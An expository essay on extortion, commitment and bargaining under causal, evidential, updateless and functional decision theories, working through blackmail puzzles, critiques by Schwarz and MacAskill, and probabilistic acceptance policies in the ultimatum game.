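# Extortion and commitment in bargaining with a superintelligence: how updateless decision theory treats threats, and whether people can do the same

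## Threats, commitments and policies: the background

Extortion is the use of a threat to get something from its target. Economists have studied when threats work since the 1950s, and much of their answer concerns commitment, specifically which side can bind itself and whether the other side can tell. Since 2009, a smaller group of writers, most of them interested in artificial intelligence, has argued that a rational agent doesn't need to bind herself. She can ask how she would have wanted to respond to threats before any arrived, and then respond that way even when doing so leaves her worse off. An extorter who can predict her has little reason to threaten her. It is much less clear whether people can do this, particularly when facing a superintelligence, a mind that is far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, including prediction.

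Suppose a former employee has copied a company's customer files and writes to the owner, threatening to publish them unless she pays him $10,000. Publication would cost her $200,000 in lawsuits and lost business. It would also make him more likely to be prosecuted, a risk we can value at $5,000.

His letter contains a threat in the ordinary sense: a conditional promise to harm someone, made to change what that person does, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. People dispute borderline cases, such as a lender's right to foreclose, but the letter clearly fits the definition.

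### Why many threats are empty

Suppose the owner refuses. The ex-employee can then publish, which costs him $5,000, or drop the matter, which costs him nothing. He gets no money from her either way, so if he cares only about his own returns, he drops it. She can work this out before she answers, so she refuses, and he can predict that she will. Game theorists call such a threat empty.

The early formalism of game theory hid the problem. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Roger Myerson (2009) recounts how John von Neumann in 1928 defined games as sequences of moves, then reduced each game to a single stage at which all the players choose complete strategies simultaneously. In 1951 John Nash proposed his equilibrium as the general solution. It is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The one-stage version of the extortion case has a Nash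 equilibrium in which the threat works. He plans to publish if she refuses, and she plans to pay. She would rather lose $10,000 than $200,000, and he has no reason to change his plan because she pays and he never has to carry out the threat. Yet he would not publish if she actually refused.

Subgame perfection is the stricter test that rules this out. It requires each player's strategy to be the best available from every point in the game onward, including points the players never reach. To apply it, one starts at the last move, works out what the person moving there would do, and reasons backwards. In the case of the files, the only outcome that passes this test is the one where she would refuse and he would not publish.

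That result depends on his playing only once and not wanting revenge, and on her knowing both. An extorter with fifty more companies on his list might well publish at a loss to keep the others paying.

### Binding oneself

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He thought of this as commitment, a restriction on one's later choices that others can know about and that holds even when keeping it leaves one worse off. He recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games, and that he kept seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote it up.

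The ex-employee could make his threat credible by depositing $20,000 with an accomplice, who will return it only on proof that the owner has paid or that the files are public. If she then refuses, publishing costs him $5,000 and holding back costs him $20,000, so he would publish. Once she learns of the deposit, she does better to pay. He has earned $10,000 by making it more expensive for himself to hold back.

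The target of extortion can also commit in advance. Suppose that before any letter comes, the owner signs an enforceable contract under which she forfeits $300,000 if she ever pays a demand of this kind. Paying would then cost her $310,000, against $200,000 for letting him publish. Anyone who knows about the contract can see that threatening her will bring in nothing. But if she signs after he has made his deposit, he publishes and both of them lose. Each side therefore has a reason to commit quickly, and if both hurry equally, they can end up with the worst available outcome.

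*Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) defines credible commitment as the ability to make threats or promises credibly. A case about a promise is the easiest introduction to the newer theories, because it raises the same difficulty as a threat without involving an extortionist.

### The hitchhiker

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a numerical version of a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The puzzle is whether the agent should pay once she is in the city.

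Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal consequences, given what she now knows. In the city, she knows the ride is over. Paying would make her $1,000 poorer and have no other effect she cares about, so she keeps the money.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. She already knows that she survived, so the only news in paying would be that she had lost $1,000, and she also keeps the money.

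Both agents can foresee this while still in the desert. Neither can honestly say she will pay, so the driver, who can tell, leaves them there.

(The two theories do come apart elsewhere. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, imagines a world in which smoking is harmless, but a gene that disposes people to smoke also gives them cancer. The EDT agent gives up cigarettes, since smoking would be bad news about her genes. The CDT agent smokes, since her genes are what they are.)

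Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. Here, that includes both her own head in the city and the driver's earlier forecast in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum without any signal passing between them. When the FDT agent imagines keeping the money, she also has to imagine that the driver foresaw it and that she probably died as a result. So she pays, and because the driver could predict that she would, she gets the ride.

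Updateless decision theory (UDT) leads to the same act by a slightly different route. The agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face. She chooses the policy that looks best given the beliefs she held before observing anything, then follows it whatever she observes. People often call UDT, FDT and related theories logical decision theories (LDT).

### Choosing a whole policy

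UDT comes from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by Wei Dai (2009) on the web forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code and to one long string that holds all its memories and sensory data. He models the universe as a program that runs the algorithm somewhere inside it. When the algorithm chooses an output for a given string, every part of the universe that calls it on that string receives that output, and one of those parts may be a predictor's simulation. Most decision theories have the agent first discard the possibilities that her observations rule out and then choose. Dai's algorithm, which was later called "updateless", skips the explicit discarding.

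In the original version the algorithm picked an output for one input at a time. Dai soon amended it to pick the entire mapping from inputs to outputs in one go, which matters when, for example, two copies of an agent receive different inputs and need to give different answers. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the amended rule as follows:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) · *U*(*E*)

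Here *f* is a policy, and EU(*f*) is its expected utility. *E* is one complete way that things might go (formally, a list of execution histories, one for each program the agent cares about), and the sum Σ runs over all of them. *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values *E*, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability that *E* would come about if she followed *f*. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility, *f*\*, without using any observations. When she then observes an input *X*, she does whatever *f*\* assigns to *X*.

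For the hitchhiker, the policies that matter differ in a single entry, the one for "I am in the city". Assume that the driver errs equally often in both directions. An agent whose policy is to pay gets the ride 99% of the time and loses $1,000, and the other 1% of the time the driver misjudges her and she dies:

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

An agent whose policy is to keep the money dies 99% of the time and rides free otherwise, for an expected value of −$990,000. With these stakes, paying is the better policy once the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a common misconception that such problems arise only with perfect predictors, and the arithmetic here supports them. When the stakes are closer together, accuracy matters much more.

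Soares and Fallenstein also argue for ranking policies rather than acts. An agent who ranks policies can always choose "respond to each observation exactly as an ordinary reasoner would", and she will if that policy is best. An ordinary reasoner cannot imitate her in return, because once she has taken her observation into account she cannot act as though she hadn't. Soares and Fallenstein credit an earlier form of the idea to David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing global policies.

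This argument shows that the policy-chooser does at least as well when judged by her *prior* beliefs. She may still do badly in a particular case, and know it. In Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than the policy of refusing. But the agent who has to pay has already seen heads and will receive nothing. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of CDT and EDT refuse at this point, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

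Refusing extortion involves the same kind of trade-off. A policy of refusal benefits the owner of the customer files by deterring extortion letters. If someone sends one anyway and carries out the threat, she loses $200,000. If her prior beliefs were wrong, for example because she overestimated how well extorters judge character, she chose the policy based on a false estimate of how often she would suffer that loss.

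### Which part does the work, and what remains unfinished

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, split FDT into two components. One is updatelessness, which means the agent evaluates decision rules without conditioning on what she has seen. The other is a logical notion of causation, on which changing her rule also changes every other instance of it. Updatelessness is enough in the hitchhiker case, since a CDT agent who ranked policies from the start would also pay the driver. The logical component matters when, for instance, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate) against an exact copy of herself. The FDT agent cooperates there, but the updateless CDT agent still defects because nothing she does physically affects the copy.

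The logical component is also the weak spot. To use it, an agent has to know what else would be different if her decision procedure gave a different output, and since the procedure gives only the output it gives, she is reasoning about a mathematical impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues say more bluntly that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what the dependencies are. Dai's formula has the same gap, because he assumed a "mathematical intuition" (the *M* in the formula) without constructing it.

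Another objection is that the theory gives the wrong answer even where everyone can follow it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a case that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as exactly equivalent to the hitchhiker's. An agent sees two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1,000,000 because a predictor foresaw that the agent, on seeing both full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, since that guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that people who take one box mostly end up richer than people who take both, but he argues that a situation can reward an irrational choice without making it rational.

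Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents would themselves precommit to taking one box if they had advance notice. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had. The two sides agree about the payoffs but disagree about whether "rational" applies to the individual act or to the policy behind it. I don't expect more examples to settle that, but on both views, someone who can still choose what sort of person to be should become one who pays the driver. The dispute makes a practical difference later, when she has the letter in her hand and a respectable theory recommends paying up.

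### Device, disposition or theory

Three different things can hold an agent to a policy once keeping it has become disadvantageous. The simplest is an outside device, such as a deposit or a contract. It works whatever the agent believes about rationality, and the other side can check it by reading the paperwork, without any insight into her mind. But somebody has to set it up in time and pay for it. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss reliance on ad hoc precommitments as "inelegant, expensive, and impractical".

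A disposition that others can read works as a commitment without a written agreement. The driver in the desert looks for such a disposition in her passenger's face. A shop owner with a famous temper may have one too, if everybody in town expects her to fight a demand whatever the consequences. A disposition deters only people who can detect it, so how well this works depends on them as much as on the person who has it.

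An agent who really follows UDT or FDT doesn't need a contract or a temper to commit her to refusing. She refuses because refusing is part of the best policy, and she sees no reason to reconsider when the letter arrives. For those who side with Schwarz about the boxes, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a softer version, in which the agent keeps to the policy out of something like cooperation with her past self. According to the post, this version gives the same recommendations. In either version, the extorter still has to be able to tell that the agent will refuse, because an owner whose resolve never to pay is invisible will get as many letters as her neighbours.

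An AI system could have both the theory and the readable disposition, since other agents can copy or inspect its code. Humans, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, rarely meet exact copies of themselves or oracle-like predictors of their behaviour. A superintelligence might come close to being such a predictor, and it might read a person's dispositions, including a disposition to give in, more accurately than she can herself. Which of the three does a human have: the device, the readable disposition, or the theory?

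## The blackmail letter from a predictor

In the case of the customer files, the threat was empty because the ex-employee could still back down after a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares remove that option in an example they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer holds information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program, only the target can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. When the program starts, it notifies her with a blackmail letter.

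Publication would hurt him as badly as her, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay on receiving the letter. He is a perfect predictor. Suppose she has received the letter. Should she pay?

This threat is credible because the blackmailer has no decision left to make by the time she reads the letter. She could only have been protected earlier, when he tried to predict what she would do.

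### What the theories advise

A CDT agent asks what her act will cause. The program is already running, and she can't change that now. She loses $1,000 if she wires the money and $1,000,000 if she doesn't, so she pays.

An EDT agent asks which act would be better news, given everything she has observed, including the letter. News that she paid would mean losing $1,000, while news that she refused would mean losing $1,000,000, so she pays too. The blackmailer can follow both agents' reasoning, so he knows that both are safe to blackmail. A day earlier, either agent would have paid for a contract that bound her to refuse.

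An FDT agent asks what would be different if her decision procedure gave a different output for the input "a letter has come". That output determines both what she does and what the blackmailer foresaw, since he made his forecast by working out what her procedure would do. So she compares two complete histories. If the output is "pay", he foresees payment and starts the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", he foresees refusal and doesn't start the program, and she loses nothing, so she refuses.

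The recipient does take the letter into account, though she can seem to ignore it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formalism, her observation determines which output she is choosing. If no letter had come, she would be choosing the output for the input "no letter". But even after receiving the letter, she still considers histories in which it was never sent.

If the predictor is perfect, a policy of refusing to pay never hurts the person who holds it, because she never gets a letter. Anyone who does get one will pay, even if she thinks she won't. A committed refuser can receive the letter and face losing $1,000,000 only if the predictor can make mistakes.

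### Blackmailing a trading program

Soares and Fallenstein had already used the same structure in a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can therefore predict it perfectly. The researcher builds a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent has paid $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

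CDT again recommends paying once the virus has been released. But a designer who uses CDT to decide what kind of agent to send into this situation will build one that refuses to pay. An updateless version of CDT, which ranks whole policies, also refuses.

That version fails in their next case, retro blackmail. The researcher copies the agent's original source code, and the agent can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides about the virus. A CDT agent won't turn itself into a refuser, though that seems the obvious choice, because it reasons that the researcher is studying the old copy and that nothing it does now can causally affect what the old copy does. If the virus is coming anyway, it would rather be able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since it expects a refuser to lose $150 million and a payer to lose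 $100 million.

A UDT agent notices that the old copy faces the same choice about rewriting and will decide the same way. It makes the change, the researcher predicts this, and no virus appears. For a CDT agent, then, a commitment is worth making only against people who make their predictions after it commits.

EDT has a weakness of its own, which someone can exploit with a letter that contains no threat. The trading agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and sends a letter asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. The letter explains all this. For an EDT agent, paying is good news because it means there is no scandal, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is one. By Soares and Fallenstein's figures,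 an agent that pays such letters expects to lose $100.2 million, and one that ignores them expects to lose $0.6 million. CDT, UDT and FDT all recommend ignoring the letter.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a fallible version of mechanical blackmail. Suppose that there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly takes a refuser for a payer. Then a payer always gets the letter and loses $1,000, while a refuser loses $1,000,000 on 0.09% of occasions, or $900 on average. The FDT agent refuses, even when she has the letter and knows that it came by mistake. With a slightly worse predictor she pays. (The paper puts the error rate in this second example at 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%. At 0.011%, refusing would cost only $110.)

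In that version he makes mistakes only about refusers. It is more natural to suppose that he gets both kinds of people right with the same probability, *q*. The paper doesn't work through this version, so the sums in the rest of this subsection are new, though they start from its payoffs. A payer gets a letter with probability *q*, and a refuser gets one with probability 1 − *q*:

Expected loss from paying: $1,000 × *q*

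Expected loss from refusing: $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*)

Refusing is better only when *q* is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. If the blackmailer is right 90% of the time, which would be impressive for a human, the payer expects to lose $900 and the refuser $100,000, so FDT recommends paying. The common claim that agents of this kind don't give in to blackmail therefore holds, with these stakes, only against a predictor who errs less than once in a thousand.

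The same condition is easier to picture as a ratio. A refuser loses 1,000 times as much per letter as a payer does, so refusing is worthwhile only if payers get more than 1,000 letters for every one that reaches a refuser. When the demand is larger relative to the damage, she needs much less help from the blackmailer's accuracy:

| Case | Demand | Damage to the target | Letters to payers per letter to refusers must exceed | Accuracy must exceed |
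|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| The customer files | $10,000 | $200,000 | 20 | 95.2% |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 1.5 | 60% |

A blackmailer who understands this will keep his demands modest. One with 90% accuracy could ask for anything up to about $111,000 in the mechanical case, and paying would still be the target's better policy. (She could also pay only some of the time, an option that comes into its own with unfair offers.)

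In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer would do better not to run the program in most populations. He loses $1,000,000 himself whenever he picks a refuser and gains only $1,000 when he picks a payer, so he needs to be more than 99.9% sure that each target will pay. With 90% accuracy, he can be that sure only if over 99% of the people he might write to are payers to begin with.

The ex-employee with the customer files has much less to lose. He stands to gain $10,000 and risks $5,000, so even if he has bound himself to publish, writing is worthwhile if more than one target in three pays. He can often be wrong about who will pay and still profit, while most of the harm falls on the refusers he misjudges. A policy of refusal therefore works best against a blackmailer who predicts well and has a lot to lose, and works badly against a careless one with little at stake.

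If a hundred blackmailers each make an independent forecast with accuracy *q*, both expected losses grow a hundredfold and the threshold stays at 99.9%. The threshold falls if blackmailers learn from one another. Suppose the first guesses the target's policy with accuracy *q*, and *m* others then learn it for certain. A payer loses a further $1,000 to each of them, while a refuser loses nothing more, so refusing becomes the better policy when *q* exceeds (1,000 − *m*)/1,001. With ten later blackmailers the threshold is 98.9%, with a hundred it is 89.9%, and with five hundred it is about 50%, which is no better than chance.

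Even a CDT agent who already has the letter will refuse if there are enough onlookers. Refusing has better causal consequences than paying if it would spare her at least 1,000 later demands of the same size. This is an ordinary reputation effect, and it works only if others learn that she refused.

### The refuser who gets a letter anyway

Reputation can give everyone a reason to refuse, so Wolfgang Schwarz excludes it from his version of the case. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he supposes that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that paying a blackmailer $1 once will keep it quiet. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not infallibly. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so your answer can't signal anything to anybody.

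Schwarz thinks it is obvious that you should pay. According to FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to get such letters. Schwarz asks how that is relevant once the letter has come: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Your only options then are to lose a dollar or be ruined. He adds that FDT evaluates refusing by looking at histories in which you don't refuse, since the whole benefit comes from cases where no letter arrives.

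The small sum raises the accuracy that the blackmailer needs for FDT to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing the $1 demand only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Against anyone less reliable, it recommends paying, as Schwarz does. Schwarz and FDT's defenders still disagree about more reliable blackmailers, and he doesn't claim to have settled the matter. He says neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

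The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, turns the complaint into a principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When someone is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. His counterexample, Bomb, has two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left because a simulation showed her taking Right. She is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect. FDT recommends Left, because agents who would take Left almost always find it empty and save $100. (One commenter points out that this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, then the sight of a bomb proves that the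 predictor made a mistake, and UDT would also recommend Right.)

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on UDT, commented on the essay that a decision problem should always come with a well-specified process for putting agents into it. He said we should then judge a policy by how it does across everyone who goes through that process, using the probabilities from before anyone has seen a box.

If a blackmailer misjudges 0.09% of a million refusers, he writes to 900 of them, who lose $1,000,000 each, or $900 million in total. The other 999,100 never hear from him. If he faces a million payers instead, he writes to all of them, and they lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. The refusers therefore lose less as a group, even though each of the 900 who received a letter would have been $999,000 better off if she had paid.

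Schwarz and MacAskill ask what one of the 900 should do next, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask which of the two groups it is better to belong to. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, argues that this conflict arises because a decision problem becomes more like a game when a predictor acts on what someone *would* do, and that this is why these theories can look irrational in an occasional unlucky branch.

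Someone who refuses only until a letter comes is a payer, and a good predictor will treat her as one. So we can't answer the two questions separately by recommending refusal as a policy and payment if a letter does come. This seems to me the best point in FDT's favour. It shows that a refuser has to be willing to lose the $1,000,000, but it doesn't show that losing it is rational, and Schwarz can still defend his view on that point.

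Schwarz can also explain why refusers get fewer letters without adopting FDT. Suppose the target is so proud that she would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit. If her pride is worth more to her than the $999,000 she would save by paying, CDT recommends refusing, and the blackmailer leaves her alone too. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would give it CDT and make it care about others. Even if purely selfish agents do better over a lifetime with FDT, he would rather judge a theory by how well agents do across a wide range of decision problems, however they got into them.

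MacAskill's alternative leaves the agent's desires as they are. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is what someone should follow. In chess, for example, the goal is checkmate, but players pursue it by following rules of thumb about rooks and queens. On the view he calls global CDT, we can judge acts and characters separately, each by its consequences. It may then be right to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, even though the refusal itself is a mistake.

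MacAskill also doubts that refusing to pay deters blackmail unless the forecast depends in the right way on the target's reasoning. A predictor might use a crude trait, such as whether someone is English or Scottish. If a blackmailer writes to every English address because the English tend to pay, an English person who would refuse gets as many letters as her neighbours. Her policy protects nobody, and on MacAskill's reading FDT will give the same recommendation as CDT. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. I think they should in the case of blackmail, since refusing would not have changed the forecast.

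Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on what she does in the situation at hand. They admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, shows why the definition matters by describing a demon who gives $1,000,000 to people because they would have taken both boxes in a different problem. Similarly, an eccentric patron might reward everyone who would pay a blackmailer and no one who would refuse. A commenter answers that such demons are rare, whereas people constantly judge each other before extending trust. That seems right about extortion as well, since being known as someone who pays rarely brings in money. But this depends on the world we live in, and someone who expected to meet the patron more often than the blackmailer should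 prefer to be a payer.

### Refusal as a promise to oneself

In July 2026, Elias Schmied's post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposed a way around the argument about the word "rational". Schmied starts from the point, accepted by everyone in the dispute, that if you could bind yourself in advance to refuse a near-perfect predictor's blackmail, you should. Without waiting for a particular blackmailer, you could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, which Schmied calls the "great commitment".

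On this reading, decision theory is about which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" is about what we should bind our future selves to do, even if doing it will be irrational when the time comes. The woman with the letter refuses because she had already committed to refusing, and she doesn't have to believe that her refusal changes the past or is the best act now open to her.

One reader objected that this gives up too much. The reader argued that what counts as rational is a question about what people ought to do, and that we shouldn't concede that refusing is irrational before ruling out a better account of rationality. Schmied has some sympathy with this. In an exchange on his own site, he says he thinks FDT's proponents are right to call the locally irrational act correct, but that they explain it badly. He offers the commitment reading to people who can't accept that such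 an act is correct.

Schwarz's work on binding suggests how a sceptic might take up the offer. He writes that someone who has truly bound herself no longer makes a decision when the time comes, but carries out her plan like an automaton. A rational person could therefore refuse the blackmailer without ever having rationally decided to. But this requires a mind that can be made to work that way. Schmied compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which sometimes works. A letter that puts $1,000,000 at risk is a much harder test, and Schmied leaves it as an empirical question whether such a resolution would hold when the stakes are life and death.

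The date of the commitment matters too. Schmied thinks this is hardly a problem for human beings, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would later commit. In retro blackmail, somebody has made that prediction. A blackmailer who had twenty years of a woman's letters and emails, and could predict her from them, wouldn't need to know what she resolved last week. He could work out whether her earlier self was likely to make such a resolution and keep it, and write to her if she wasn't.

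## The unfair split: accepting a bad offer only some of the time

The targets in the blackmail cases wanted nothing from their blackmailers, so they lost nothing if a policy of refusal kept the letters away. But in most bargaining, both sides stand to gain from a deal, and someone who turns down a bad offer loses her own share and denies the other side theirs.

Economists study this problem with the ultimatum game. An experimenter provides $10, and one player, the proposer, offers part of it to the other, the responder. If she accepts, she gets what he offered and he keeps the rest. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once. For simplicity, we'll assume he has to offer a whole number of dollars.

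A responder who follows CDT will take $1, because by the time she hears the offer, refusing would leave her with nothing. A responder who follows EDT will do the same, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who follows UDT or another logical decision theory also considers how her answer affects the offer, since the proposer may have predicted it. If he predicts that she would refuse anything below $5, his best offer is $5.

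The same reasoning supports greedier policies. In the Arbital entry *Ultimatum Game*, which he last edited in August 2016, Yudkowsky considers a responder who would refuse anything below $9. A CDT proposer who can predict this will offer her $9, because keeping $1 is the best he can do. But a proposer can be just as stubborn about keeping $9, and if he meets this responder, both get nothing. The responder needs a policy that doesn't reward greed but also doesn't lose the $10 whenever two people disagree slightly about what is fair.

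### Accepting less, provided the other side gets less too

Yudkowsky's first answer, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of safe AI. He imagines two agents who will play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

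If both cooperate throughout, they finish with (12, 12). If they can't agree, they defect throughout and finish with (8, 8). Suppose he insists on defecting in one of the four rounds while she cooperates in all of them, for a result of (9, 14), with her score first. She would gain a point by agreeing. But if she agrees, everyone who reads her code will offer her (9, 14) instead of (12, 12).

Yudkowsky assumes she has some notion of a fair outcome, here (12, 12). Under his rule, she may accept less than her fair share only if the other agent also gets less than his. Suppose the other agent honestly believes (11, 13) is fair. She shouldn't accept that, since it would reward him for a skewed idea of fairness. She can accept (10, 11), which is better for both than (8, 8) but worse for both than (12, 12). He would have done better by agreeing with her in the first place, so she has given nobody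 a reason to disagree with her.

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent could list outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each step down the list is worse for both sides, but the agent making the list loses more, as in (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet before either agent gives up on a deal.

### From the rule to a probability

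In the ultimatum game, the responder can only accept or refuse the offer, but she can create an in-between outcome by leaving her answer partly to chance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post suggested this response to the agent who wants (11, 13). If the other agent accepts his terms with 80% probability, he expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as he would have got from the fair outcome, and the other agent expects 10.4. Yudkowsky developed the idea in the Arbital entry and later put it into his novel *planecrash*, where older children teach it to younger ones. The post *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the passage for a $10 game and describes an attempt to use the method at work.

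To derive the probability, suppose the responder considers $5 fair and gets an offer of $*x*, which is less. If she accepts with probability *p*, the proposer expects *p* × (10 − *x*). A fair offer would have brought him $5 for certain. So a low offer does him no good as long as

*p* < 5 / (10 − *x*)

She doesn't want *p* any lower than that requires, because she loses $*x* herself whenever she refuses. So she accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − *x*). If he offers $4, for instance, he would keep $6, and she accepts slightly less than five times in six.

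| Offer to her | Probability that she accepts | He expects | She expects | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | none |
| $4 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71.4% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The table shows the limiting values. In practice she reduces each probability slightly, and reduces it more for worse offers, so that his average payoff falls slightly as his offer gets worse. Arbital's formula does this by raising 5/(10 − *x*) to the power 1.01, which gives him about $4.99 on average if he offers $4 and $4.97 if he offers $1.

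Other policies also make $5 his best offer, but they waste more. For example, she could accept an offer of $*x* with probability *x*/10. He would still do best to offer $5, but she would turn down fair offers half the time.

The same derivation works when a refusal leaves the other side with something other than zero. Let *F* be what he would get from the fair outcome, *G* what he gets if she gives in, and *D* what he gets if she refuses. Giving in doesn't reward him as long as

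*p* < (*F* − *D*) / (*G* − *D*)

For the agent who wants (11, 13), this is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or the commenter's 80%. It also applies to blackmail, where the fair outcome gives the blackmailer nothing. For the ex-employee who has bound himself to publish the customer files, the limit is $5,000/$15,000, so the owner can pay just under a third of the time without making his letter worth sending. If he sends it anyway, she expects to lose about $137,000, compared with $200,000 if she always refuses.

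In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer loses $1,000,000 whenever he publishes, so his target can pay 99.9% of the time without making the letter profitable. A letter sent by mistake then costs her about $2,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would cost if she always refused. This would make the example much less troubling, but only if the blackmailer can tell someone who pays 99.9% of the time from someone who always pays, a much finer distinction than the one between a payer and a refuser. If he can't, he will write to her as readily as to someone who always pays.

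### What refusing costs

The last column of the table shows the cost of refusing. The responder bears the whole loss compared with an even split, since the proposer expects about $5 whatever he offers. How much this should worry her depends on why she gets low offers.

A proposer who hopes to profit from a low offer won't make one if he knows her policy, so the policy costs her money only when someone misjudges her or doesn't know what she will do. Suppose that some proposers know her policy and respond to it, while the others offer $1 to everyone. If she accepted everything, they would all offer her $1. With the probabilistic policy, she gets $5 from those who know about it and an average of 56 cents from the rest. This earns her more than accepting everything would if more than one proposer in ten knows her policy. If she refused everything below $5, more than one in five would have to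 know.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that announcing a flat refusal would deter a calculating proposer just as well, and that an optimistic one might even see the published odds as a reason to try a low offer. Both points seem correct. Against a proposer who only wants gain, the probabilistic policy adds no deterrence, and its only advantage is how much the responder recovers when a low offer comes anyway.

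She may also have to refuse more often because other responders accept bad offers too readily. In Arbital's example, responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, so a proposer expects $4.90 from making one. If more than one responder in 14 is a "dove" who accepts such offers 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better to offer everyone $3. If a fifth of responders would accept anything, the rest must cut their acceptance of $1 offers from 56% to 44% to deter proposers from making them. If more than five in nine would accept anything, the others can't deter a $1 offer even by always refusing it.

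The two players may also honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the proposer did more of the work that earned the $10 and sincerely believes he should get $6. He offers $4, and the responder, who sincerely believes in an even split, refuses one time in six. On average they lose $1.67 between them, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. Knowing her policy needn't make him change his offer, because he isn't trying to see what he can get away with.

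Even if she could recognise sincerity, her policy would have to treat a sincere claim to $6 in the same way as a cynical one. If she accepted all sincere claims, anyone who talked himself into believing that he deserved more would get more. She therefore sometimes rejects offers from honest people under a policy that she needs because of dishonest ones.

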